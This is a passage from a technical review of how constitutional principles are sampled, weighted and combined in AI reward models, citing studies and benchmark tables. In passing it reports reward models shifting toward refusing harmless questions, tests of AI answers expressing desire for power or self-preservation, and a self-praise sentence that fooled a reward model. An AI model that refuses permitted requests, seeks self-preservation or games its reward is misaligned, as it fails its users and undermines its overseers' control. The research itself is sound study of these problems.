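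Li and colleagues prove that the rules whose ratings differ most within a pair provide the most information about the correct label. The proof assumes that the rules err independently and that a rule is more likely to be right when its ratings differ more. The second assumption fails when a confident misreading produces a large difference. The proof also assumes that each pair has one correct label, which is doubtful when two principles conflict.

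Two of the researchers' own examples show how the method can go wrong. In one, a user asked the model to answer like Chandler, a sarcastic character in the sitcom *Friends*. The selected rules included avoiding rudeness and judgemental language and keeping a respectful tone, so the method preferred the less sarcastic reply. The researchers present this choice as sensible, although sarcasm was part of the request. In the other, a user asked for ideas for pet videos. The selected rules included support for privacy, while the rule on animal welfare was left out because both responses satisfied it.

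To compare labelling methods, the researchers fine-tuned an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters on 1,000 labelled pairs. They tested it on the safety part of RewardBench, which has 740 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly. The last two columns cover subsets of the test.

| How the 1,000 pairs were labelled | All 740 prompts | 136 questions to refuse ("Do Not Answer") | 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous |
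|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 92.7 | 77.2 | 96.4 |
| Five rules, the same for every pair | 92.9 | 77.2 | 96.0 |
| Five random rules per pair | 93.3 | 79.9 | 95.4 |
| All 100 rules | 93.9 | 81.6 | 95.6 |
| Five rules chosen by GPT-4 | 92.8 | 75.7 | 96.4 |
| GPT-4's preference, without rules | 93.4 | 79.4 | 96.0 |
| Five rules chosen by the Rule Adapter | 95.1 | 91.2 | 93.2 |

Using all 100 rules beat using five random rules by 0.6 points, or four or five prompts out of 740. The rules chosen by the Rule Adapter beat the full list by 1.2 points, or nine prompts. With them, the reward model got 13 more prompts right among those that should be refused and six fewer among the harmless ones, with small changes elsewhere. The selected rules therefore made the reward model favour refusals more, including for harmless requests.

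The same thing happened when Li and colleagues used the method to relabel Anthropic's human preference data. With 5,000 pairs, the new labels gave a higher safety score than the human labels (93.7 compared with 91.2), but a lower score on harmless questions that sound dangerous (89.6 compared with 94.0). That second score had been 91.6 with 1,000 relabelled pairs, so more training made the problem worse. Further training with the selected rules also lowered the reward model's score on ordinary chat from 96.6 to 92.2.

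Li and colleagues describe the random-rule condition as mirroring Constitutional AI, but it averaged five rules per pair and rounded the result, which removes some of the noise of a single draw. The starting model was also accurate before training, and using only 1,000 pairs limited how much it could change. Both probably make random sampling look less harmful than it would be for a reward model trained from scratch on one principle per pair.

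The advantage of selection may also be smaller than it appears in the table. The researchers tried several numbers of selected rules on the same benchmark. Five rules scored 94.9, averaged over two training runs, while 1, 3, 10, 15, 20, 50 and 100 rules all scored between 93.6 and 94.2. They also chose the weight $\gamma$ on this benchmark. Because the results were nearly flat on either side of five rules, the peak there may be partly due to chance.

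### Replacing the list with one broad principle

A single broad principle would avoid conflicts between written principles. Kundu and colleagues tested one that amounts to "do what's best for humanity", but they wrote nine versions of it and still drew one at random for each comparison. Under one version, the better response is the one that someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer. Under another, it is the one that is less of a threat to humanity. These versions are close enough in meaning that they should conflict less often than the original principles about harm and tone, but the researchers did not measure this.

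Their most controlled experiment trained two reward models on the same prompts and responses, but with labels from different principles. One model's labels came from principles that targeted five specific problems, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation, with four principles for each problem. The other model's labels came from the nine broad versions. Each test question had one harmless answer and at least one that expressed a problematic desire.

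The targeted principles did slightly better on these tests. The broad ones came close on some traits but were weak on others. For example, the reward model trained with the broad principles preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time on questions about an AI's insistence on its own identity. On a separate test of 500 pairs about ordinary harmfulness, the broad principles did better than the targeted ones. When the training prompts were more varied, the reward model trained with the broad principles also beat one of the same size trained on human labels for helpfulness and harm.

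The broad principles worked well on the trait tests only with the largest reward models, which had 175 billion parameters. Performance jumped between 52 billion and 175 billion. Even small models learned to recognise ordinary harm fairly well.

Kundu and colleagues also trained policies on the results, and a policy that learned only from the broad principle became evasive after about 250 training steps. When the researchers added human helpfulness labels, crowdworkers found the policy as helpful as a standard Constitutional AI policy and nearly as harmless. The researchers rounded the AI labels here to hard labels, like the human ones.

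With a broad principle, the reward model learns the feedback model's judgement of what is good for humanity. Someone who loves humanity might prefer the response that lectures the flatmate's victim, because it discourages revenge, or the one that gives friendly advice, because it is more likely to work. The feedback model still has to choose, and may settle such conflicts the same way every time, though nobody has written down how. The labels would look consistent even if many people disagreed with the choice. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a broad principle leaves important ethical questions to an opaque AI model, and conclude that specific principles still give finer control over particular harms.

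### Do developers still draw principles at random?

In October 2023, Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic were still drawing both their targeted and their broad principles at random. They cited an earlier finding that a mixture of principles produced more robust reward models.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution is harder to use this way because it is no longer a list of principles. To label comparisons with it, a developer would have to put the whole document in the prompt or select relevant passages. In either case, the labels would depend on how the feedback model weighs the text, as in the experiments by Clifford and colleagues.

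In November 2026, Bell and colleagues proposed a method that trains on sets of principles instead of single ones. They drew 8 to 15 principles for each example from a pool of 125 and trained the model to draft a response, check it against the set and revise it if necessary. An AI judge compared the drafts and revisions, and its verdicts supplied most of the reward without a separate reward model. The principles were still drawn at random, but the model received them along with the prompt, so they were not hidden context.

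The researchers compared this method with their own replication of Constitutional AI, starting both from the same 7-billion-parameter model. When both models received the principles in their prompts, an AI judge preferred the new method's responses 77.1% of the time on general principles, 72.4% on medical ones and 59.0% on financial ones. It is unclear how much of this advantage came from judging against a whole set of principles, because the new method also taught the model to reason about its principles and revise its answers.

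## Can a reward model keep the principles apart?

A reward model can keep the principles apart if the developers store the drawn principle with each label. They can then train a separate reward model for each principle and combine the scores later, or train one reward model that takes the principle as input along with the prompt and the response. Opposite labels on a pair then no longer conflict, because each reflects a different principle. The developers still have to decide how much weight to give each principle. If they draw principles at random during reinforcement learning, they again average over the principles, but with scores instead of labels.

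### One reward model per principle

Let $R_i(x,y)$ be the score from a reward model that learned only from labels made under principle $i$. For the flatmate pair, the harm model learns to score the lecture 2.2 points above the friendly answer, and the tone model learns to score it 2.2 points below. During reinforcement learning, the policy earns the combined reward

$$r(x,y) = f\bigl(R_1(x,y),\dots,R_n(x,y)\bigr)$$

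where $f$ is a rule that the developers choose. Distributional preference learning also represents disagreement, but it estimates only how widely a response's score varies, without identifying the principle that scored it low.

Using separate models also removes one way that a response preferred by every principle can be ranked below the alternative. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats each principle as a voter and studies a single reward model fitted to all the voters' comparisons. It proves that such a model can violate unanimity even if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters.

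They explain the failure as a limit on the total width of the model's score gaps. Conflicting labels penalise wide gaps, so the model cannot make every gap wide. Common comparisons, and comparisons between very different responses, take up most of the available width, so the model may not learn a small but unanimous preference.

If each principle has its own reward model, the principles don't share one model's limited capacity, but a model for one principle can still make the same kind of error. In Hollender and Kraiczy's example with one voter and three responses, capping the size of the parameters is enough to reverse one of the voter's preferences. They also explore keeping a single model and changing the data. They prove that a linear reward model satisfies unanimity, under some further assumptions, if the differences between compared responses are all the same size and point in every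 direction equally often. The differences between a real language model's responses are unlikely to be spread so evenly.

### Four rules for combining the scores

Return to the user who has taken a sleeping tablet, and suppose that the constitution has six principles. A harm principle favours the warning not to drive by 4 points. Two friendliness principles each favour the advice to have a coffee and drive by 1 point, and three other principles are irrelevant. The separate models might give these scores:

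| Response | Harm | Friendliness | Cordiality | Each irrelevant principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning not to drive | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Advice to have a coffee and drive | −3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Four common rules for combining $n$ scores are the weighted sum, the worst case, the lower quantile and the variance penalty:

$$f_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i=1}^n w_i R_i, \qquad f_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad f_{\text{quantile}} = Q_\alpha\bigl(R_1,\dots,R_n\bigr)$$

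$$f_{\text{variance}} = \bar R - \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \bigl(R_i-\bar R\bigr)^2, \qquad \bar R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n R_i$$

Here $Q_\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the scores across principles. With six principles and $\alpha = 1/3$, it is the second-lowest score. The table applies each rule to the pair. Its last column shows which response would win if the harm model scored both 3 points higher.

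| Rule | Warning | Dangerous advice | Winner | Winner after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, all weights 1/6 | 0 | −0.33 | Warning | Warning |
| Worst case | −0.5 | −3 | Warning | Dangerous advice |
| Lower quantile, $\alpha = 1/3$ | −0.5 | 0 | Dangerous advice | Dangerous advice |
| Variance penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$ | −0.13 | −1.07 | Warning | Dangerous advice |

The weighted sum puts the warning 0.33 ahead, which is the average of the six margins. A single reward model trained on the pooled labels would put it only 0.01 ahead, because no label can exceed 1. Separate models therefore have the same effect as averaging log-odds, so a serious objection counts in full.

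Under the worst-case rule, a low score on any one principle is enough to veto a response. The lower quantile removes that veto here because it skips the lowest score, which is the only one that reflects the danger.

The variance penalty lowers the score more for the response whose scores vary more across principles, which in this case is the dangerous advice. It can also make a response lose even though every principle prefers it. Suppose two principles score one response 3 and 0.2, and both score its rival 0. With $\lambda = 1$, the first response gets $1.6 - 1.96 = -0.36$ and loses to the rival's 0. The other three rules can't do this, provided that the weights in the sum are positive.

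The shift in the last column leaves the gaps between the harm model's scores unchanged, but it reverses the winner under two of the four rules. The result of Shirali and colleagues implies that, of the four, only the weighted sum never changes its winner under such a shift. To use another rule, a developer must first give the models a common zero, for example by subtracting each model's average score on a fixed set of responses.

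Equal weights in the sum do not guarantee equal influence. If the feedback model's hard verdicts under one principle go against its usual judgement 11% of the time, the reward gap for a typical pair is limited to $\log(0.89/0.11) \approx 2.1$. If its verdicts under another principle go against its usual judgement only 1% of the time, the limit is about 4.6. The principle that the feedback model applies more consistently can therefore count for more than twice as much, even if it is no more important.

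### Williams's test of separate models

In *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams tried these four rules along with the median, the geometric mean and a softened version of the worst case. Williams fine-tuned five base models, ranging from GPT-2-medium to Llama-2-7B, on open conversation data. Each model then wrote pairs of responses to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset.

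GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the pairs separately under each principle, with instructions to ignore how good the answer was in other respects. Each principle was a single quality, such as factuality, toxicity, empathy or conciseness. (The paper reports 12 principles but lists 13.) Williams trained a reward model for each one, mostly as LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to an existing model. As a result, the whole set needed no more memory during reinforcement learning than a single reward model.

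For the baseline, Williams copied Bai and colleagues' procedure, including their principles, prompt and use of worked examples, and trained one reward model on the results.

The separate models did better than the single model under every rule, and together they were better at predicting the human preferences in the dataset. Separate models built on GPT-2-medium were slightly more accurate than a single reward model built on Llama-2-7B, which has about 20 times as many parameters.

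Crowdworkers then chatted with two assistants at once and picked the better reply at each turn, making more than 4,000 choices per comparison. They preferred by a large margin the Llama-2-7B assistant trained with separate reward models. A Llama-2-7B assistant trained with the small GPT-2-medium reward models did about as well as the baseline.

GPT-4-Turbo judged assistants of every size against their baselines. The assistants' advantage was very large for GPT-2-medium and shrank as the models grew, but it was still significant at the largest size. Williams infers that the method may help less at the scale of the most capable models. One possible reason is that a larger network can represent several qualities more accurately in a single score, so separating them helps less.

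Accuracy was similar for all the rules tested, and differences between the resulting GPT-2-medium assistants were indistinguishable from noise. This is not very surprising, because when every model scores one response higher, most of the rules (the positive weighted sum, the worst case, the quantile and the median) must pick that response. Buyl and colleagues found conflicts in only a minority of pairs, so an average over ordinary prompts would mostly measure cases where the choice of rule doesn't matter. A test on conflicting pairs alone could give a different result.

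The labels for different qualities were correlated, some fairly strongly, but far from identical. Labels for avoiding sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, correlated only weakly with the rest. They were also the only ones to get a negative weight when Williams fitted the weighted sum to human preferences, which suggests that people tended to choose the more sycophantic responses. With a separate model for each quality, a developer can set that weight to zero or make it positive without collecting new labels. Doing so slightly reduced the match with the human data, as expected if people's choices favored flattery. Dropping principles, starting with those of lowest weight, also reduced accuracy.

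This experiment does not show that separation caused the improvement. The baseline used Anthropic's principles, which mostly concern harm and manners, while Williams's list included helpfulness, factuality, relevance and detail. A broader list should predict human preferences better on a dataset that is partly about helpfulness, however the developer combines the labels. Each pair also received a dozen judgements instead of one. Isolating the effect of separation would require comparing the separate reward models with a single model trained on the pooled labels from Williams's list.

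Averaging several reward models can cancel their individual errors, so Williams controlled for the number of models by also training 12 on the ordinary mixed labels and combining them with the same rules. His discussion of the results focuses on the comparison with a single model, and the control would not address the difference in principles in any case.

### Weights for a whole constitution

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution has no list of principles to separate. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, used a language model to turn it into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or helping with a harmful act. Each criterion measures one behaviour, so a higher score always means more of that behaviour. Excessively harsh feedback and excessively soft feedback, for example, are separate criteria. The grading instructions also cover responses to which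 a criterion does not apply, so the grader does not have to guess, which the original two-option format forced it to do.

The researchers kept the 89 criteria that varied in their experiments or that they wanted to adjust. A language model scored each response on each criterion, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores. To set the initial weights, the researchers had a model rank responses using the constitution, then fitted the weights that best reproduced the rankings.

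They tested the weights on three open models with 12 to 20 billion parameters. For each prompt, they picked the candidate response with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model on it. One test used only requests where the more helpful of two responses was also less safe. Increasing the weight on fulfilling requests made all three models more helpful and more harmful, including on kinds of harmful request left out of training.

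The weights had largely independent effects. Changing the weights on liberal and conservative arguments moved the models' political positions but had little effect on harmfulness. However, more weight on helpfulness pushed some models towards liberal answers, most clearly Gemma 3.

The fitted weights also showed a mistake in the labels. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but its weight was positive when fitted to Gemma 3's rankings. The researchers could correct this error, which a single blended score would have hidden. Increasing the penalty for sycophancy made the models' ratings of a poem or an argument depend much less on whether the user claimed to like it.

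Gaebler and colleagues stress that their method does not determine which priorities a developer should choose. They selected from fixed sets of responses instead of using reinforcement learning, so they did not test whether a policy trained on the weighted reward would exploit its flaws.

Averaging separate reward models can undo their benefit when the criteria are nearly opposite. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated robots with conflicting teachers, such as one who wants a robot to run fast and another who wants it to go slowly and save energy. A robot made almost no progress when trained on the pooled comparisons, or when trained to maximise the plain average of a separate reward model for each teacher. The paper's method trains several policies with different weights and lets each person choose one.

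The scoring favored that method because it used the best policy in the set for each teacher, while the averaging methods had only one policy. Letting people choose a policy also works better for robots than for a harm principle, since a user who wants help with hacking would choose the policy that gives harm the least weight.

### A reward model that reads the principle

With many principles, a developer may prefer one reward model that takes the principle's text as an input. The Bradley-Terry assumption then becomes

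$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, z) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1,z) - r(x,y_2,z)\bigr)$$

where $z$ is the principle behind the label. The model can score the lecture above the friendly answer when it reads the harm principle and below it when it reads the tone principle, so it can fit both labels. Because one network handles every principle, it might also score responses sensibly under a principle that was not in its training data.

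Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) built an early model of this kind in *SALMON*. They had a fine-tuned language model write two responses to each of about 9,800 prompts and judge them under every principle on a list. Each principle's score was the difference between the log-probabilities of choosing each response, averaged over both presentation orders.

They then drew a random subset of the principles for each prompt and replaced some with their opposites. Under the opposite of the conciseness principle, for example, a response should avoid addressing the task directly. The principle in the subset with the largest difference decided the label, and the reward model received the text of every principle in the subset.

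Suppose the differences in favour of the first response are 0.5 for conciseness, 0.8 for honesty and −2.0 for ethics. If the subset includes all three, ethics has the widest difference and the second response wins. If the draw reverses the ethics principle, its difference becomes +2.0 and the first response wins. The first response also wins if the draw leaves ethics out, because honesty then has the widest difference. The same pair can therefore enter the data with either label, and each label follows from the text of the principles drawn. Labelling by the widest difference resembles how Li and colleagues chose the most relevant safety rules for each pair, and with either method one confident misreading can determine the label.

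The model's scores depended on which principles it was given. On Anthropic's human-labelled data, with helpfulness principles, it picked the more helpful response in 72.1% of pairs and the more harmless one in 64.1%. With safety principles, the figures were 59.2% and 71.2%. But an ordinary reward model for helpfulness from Meta reached 72.0% and 71.0% without any principles, so the principles did more to control the model's choices than to improve its accuracy.

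Changing the principles helped the reward model resist a specific trick. When Sun and colleagues added a sentence of self-praise designed to fool the model, its accuracy was 17.3% with helpfulness principles and 89.8% with a principle telling the AI to avoid commenting on its own response. The developers could make this correction without collecting labels or retraining the model.

### Do the scores follow the principle?

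A reward model can receive a principle and still make little use of it. Pitis and colleagues tested this by giving models absurd instructions, such as rating responses at random. A model that followed them would agree with the original labels half the time. One 7-billion-parameter reward model agreed 80.8% of the time on one dataset, so its scores mostly reflected its usual preferences.

The researchers then fine-tuned that model on about 34,000 examples, many of them pairs in which the preferred response changes with the stated criterion. Agreement under the random-rating instruction fell to 54.2%, close to the ideal. The fine-tuned model had more trouble with an instruction to prefer bad responses. Its agreement with ordinary human choices should then have been close to zero, but it was still 51.8% on conversations from Chatbot Arena.

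In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can follow principles it has never seen. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 150 of them and tested it on the other 50. The model reasons in words before it scores and ranks a list of responses. Four larger language models supplied the correct rankings, and people checked those in the test set.

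The reward model ranked 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 67.4% for a version trained and tested without the principles. GPT-4.1 ranked 82.5% correctly, but it was one of the four models that had supplied the rankings, which probably helped its score.

In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) extracted 1,414 distinct principles, such as clarity or accuracy of information, from people's written comments on responses. They trained a model to judge whether a response satisfies a given principle. The reward is the model's log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". They compared this model with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses.

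| Reward model and test | With the principle | Without a tailored principle |
|---|---|---|
| Pitis and colleagues, pairs that reverse with the criterion | 98.5% | 51.1% |
| Yu and colleagues, 50 unseen principles | 81.9% | 67.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, RM-Bench | 83.6% | 81.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, JudgeBench | 76.3% | 70.9% |

The last two rows use benchmarks that mostly test whether a reward model can recognise a correct answer. The lower figures in those rows come from using "accuracy of information" as the principle for every pair, instead of a principle suited to the type of question. The Bradley-Terry model scored 78.5% and 68.9%, so most of the advantage over it on JudgeBench depended on someone choosing a suitable principle.

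Giving a reward model the principle improves its accuracy a lot on tests built around conflict between principles, but only modestly on other tests. Wang and colleagues also built a test of 487 pairs in which three annotators agreed on whether each response met a given criterion. Their model scored 91.6%, while the Bradley-Terry model, which was not given the criterion, scored 89.5%, a difference of about 10 pairs. Clear, accurate and relevant responses usually win whichever of these qualities is being tested.

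The training data in that study also contained little disagreement. The researchers kept a principle only if all three annotators had mentioned something similar, which cut about 1.2 million extracted principles to about 100,000. The filter removes noisy labels, but also many judgements on which reasonable people would differ.

Models of this kind also do not always transfer well. The model from Yu and colleagues scored only 62.6% on JudgeBench, in part because its judgment often changed with the order of the responses. It was right 77.1% of the time when the better response came first and 65.1% when it came second.

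### Supplying the principle during reinforcement learning

To train a policy, the developers must supply some principle each time the reward model scores a response. If they draw it at random and the policy does not read it, the policy can only maximise the average score:

$$\bar r(x,y) = \sum_z p(z)\, r(x,y,z)$$

Here $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing principle $z$. For the flatmate pair, the gaps of 2.2 and −2.2 average to zero, so the two principles cancel as they did in the labels.

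Training on the average score does not always give the same result as training on the mixed labels, though. In the sleeping-tablet question with one harm principle and two friendliness principles, suppose the two responses start out equally likely. At $\beta = 10$, a policy trained on the average score gives the dangerous advice about 0.1% of the time, compared with 43% for one trained on the mixed labels. Drawing principles at this stage is equivalent to using an equally weighted sum of separate reward models, so a single badly misread principle can also outweigh many others.

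Sun and colleagues drew three principles for each prompt during reinforcement learning. If they had drawn three of the six principles in the sleeping-tablet example and let the widest margin decide, 10 of the 20 possible draws would include the harm principle and favour the warning. Nine would include a friendliness principle but not the harm principle, and would favour the dangerous advice. The remaining draw would contain only irrelevant principles.

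To reduce this problem, Sun and colleagues sampled their ethical principle more often for prompts designed to provoke harm, and a principle on consistent reasoning more often for reasoning problems. But a question about driving home after taking a sleeping tablet doesn't look like either kind of prompt. Sun and colleagues leave adapting the choice of principles to the task for future research, and warn that balancing conflicting principles can have unexpected results.

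Wang and colleagues instead matched each training prompt with a principle taken from people's comments on responses to that prompt. The policy was not given the principle, but because the matching was not random, it could learn which qualities matter for which kinds of request. The starting model scored 44.0 on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult user requests. This training raised the score to 55.6, compared with 47.5 for training with the Bradley-Terry reward model. The principle-reading reward model in this experiment also reasoned before scoring, while the Bradley-Terry model did not, so the principles may not account for the whole difference between the two results.

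Another option is to write the priorities into one text and use it for every prompt. Yu and colleagues trained an assistant this way, using a principle that told the reward model to favour refusing harmful requests, answering safe ones and making necessary refusals gentle, in a stated order of priority. After training, the assistant refused slightly fewer safe requests and gave more constructive refusals to unsafe ones. In a separate test of wording, principles with clear priorities and structured rules generally gave better rankings. This method removes the random sampling, but developers must choose the order of priorities, and the reward model must interpret it when two goals conflict.

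Pitis and colleagues derive a formula that shows why accurate scoring is not enough. Let $\Delta_z$ be the true gap between two responses under principle $z$, and $\hat\Delta_z$ the reward model's estimate. Let $p(z \mid x)$ be the weight that principle $z$ should have for prompt $x$, and $\hat p(z \mid x)$ the weight it actually gets. The error in the combined gap is then at most

$$\sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\bigl|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z\bigr| \;+\; \sum_z \bigl|\hat\Delta_z\bigr|\,\bigl|p(z \mid x) - \hat p(z \mid x)\bigr|$$

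The left-hand sum measures errors in judging under a known principle, and the right-hand sum measures errors in weighting the principles. Suppose the harm and tone principles should count equally for the flatmate's victim, but the developers' procedure gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Even if the reward model scores perfectly under both, the combined gap is wrong by $0.2 \times 2.2 + 0.2 \times 2.2 = 0.88$. Storing the principle with each label lets training reduce the left-hand sum, but doesn't provide the right weights.

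*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that reads example comparisons instead of a written principle. The paper tests the model by reversing a varying share of the examples and checking whether it follows the reversed preference on the same share of new pairs. A model that did this perfectly would reproduce a 10 to 6 split in the examples, so whoever picks the examples also sets the weights. *AdaPRA* (2026) describes a reward model for AI agents doing data science that can revise the criteria it receives. If it does, the criterion stored with a score may not be the one used to produce that score.

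A single principle can produce contradictory labels if, for example, its idea of harm is ambiguous. Training a separate reward model for each principle or including the principle in the model's input cannot resolve this, because the model still averages the opposite labels. The developers could split the principle in two, but they would then have to choose one more weight.
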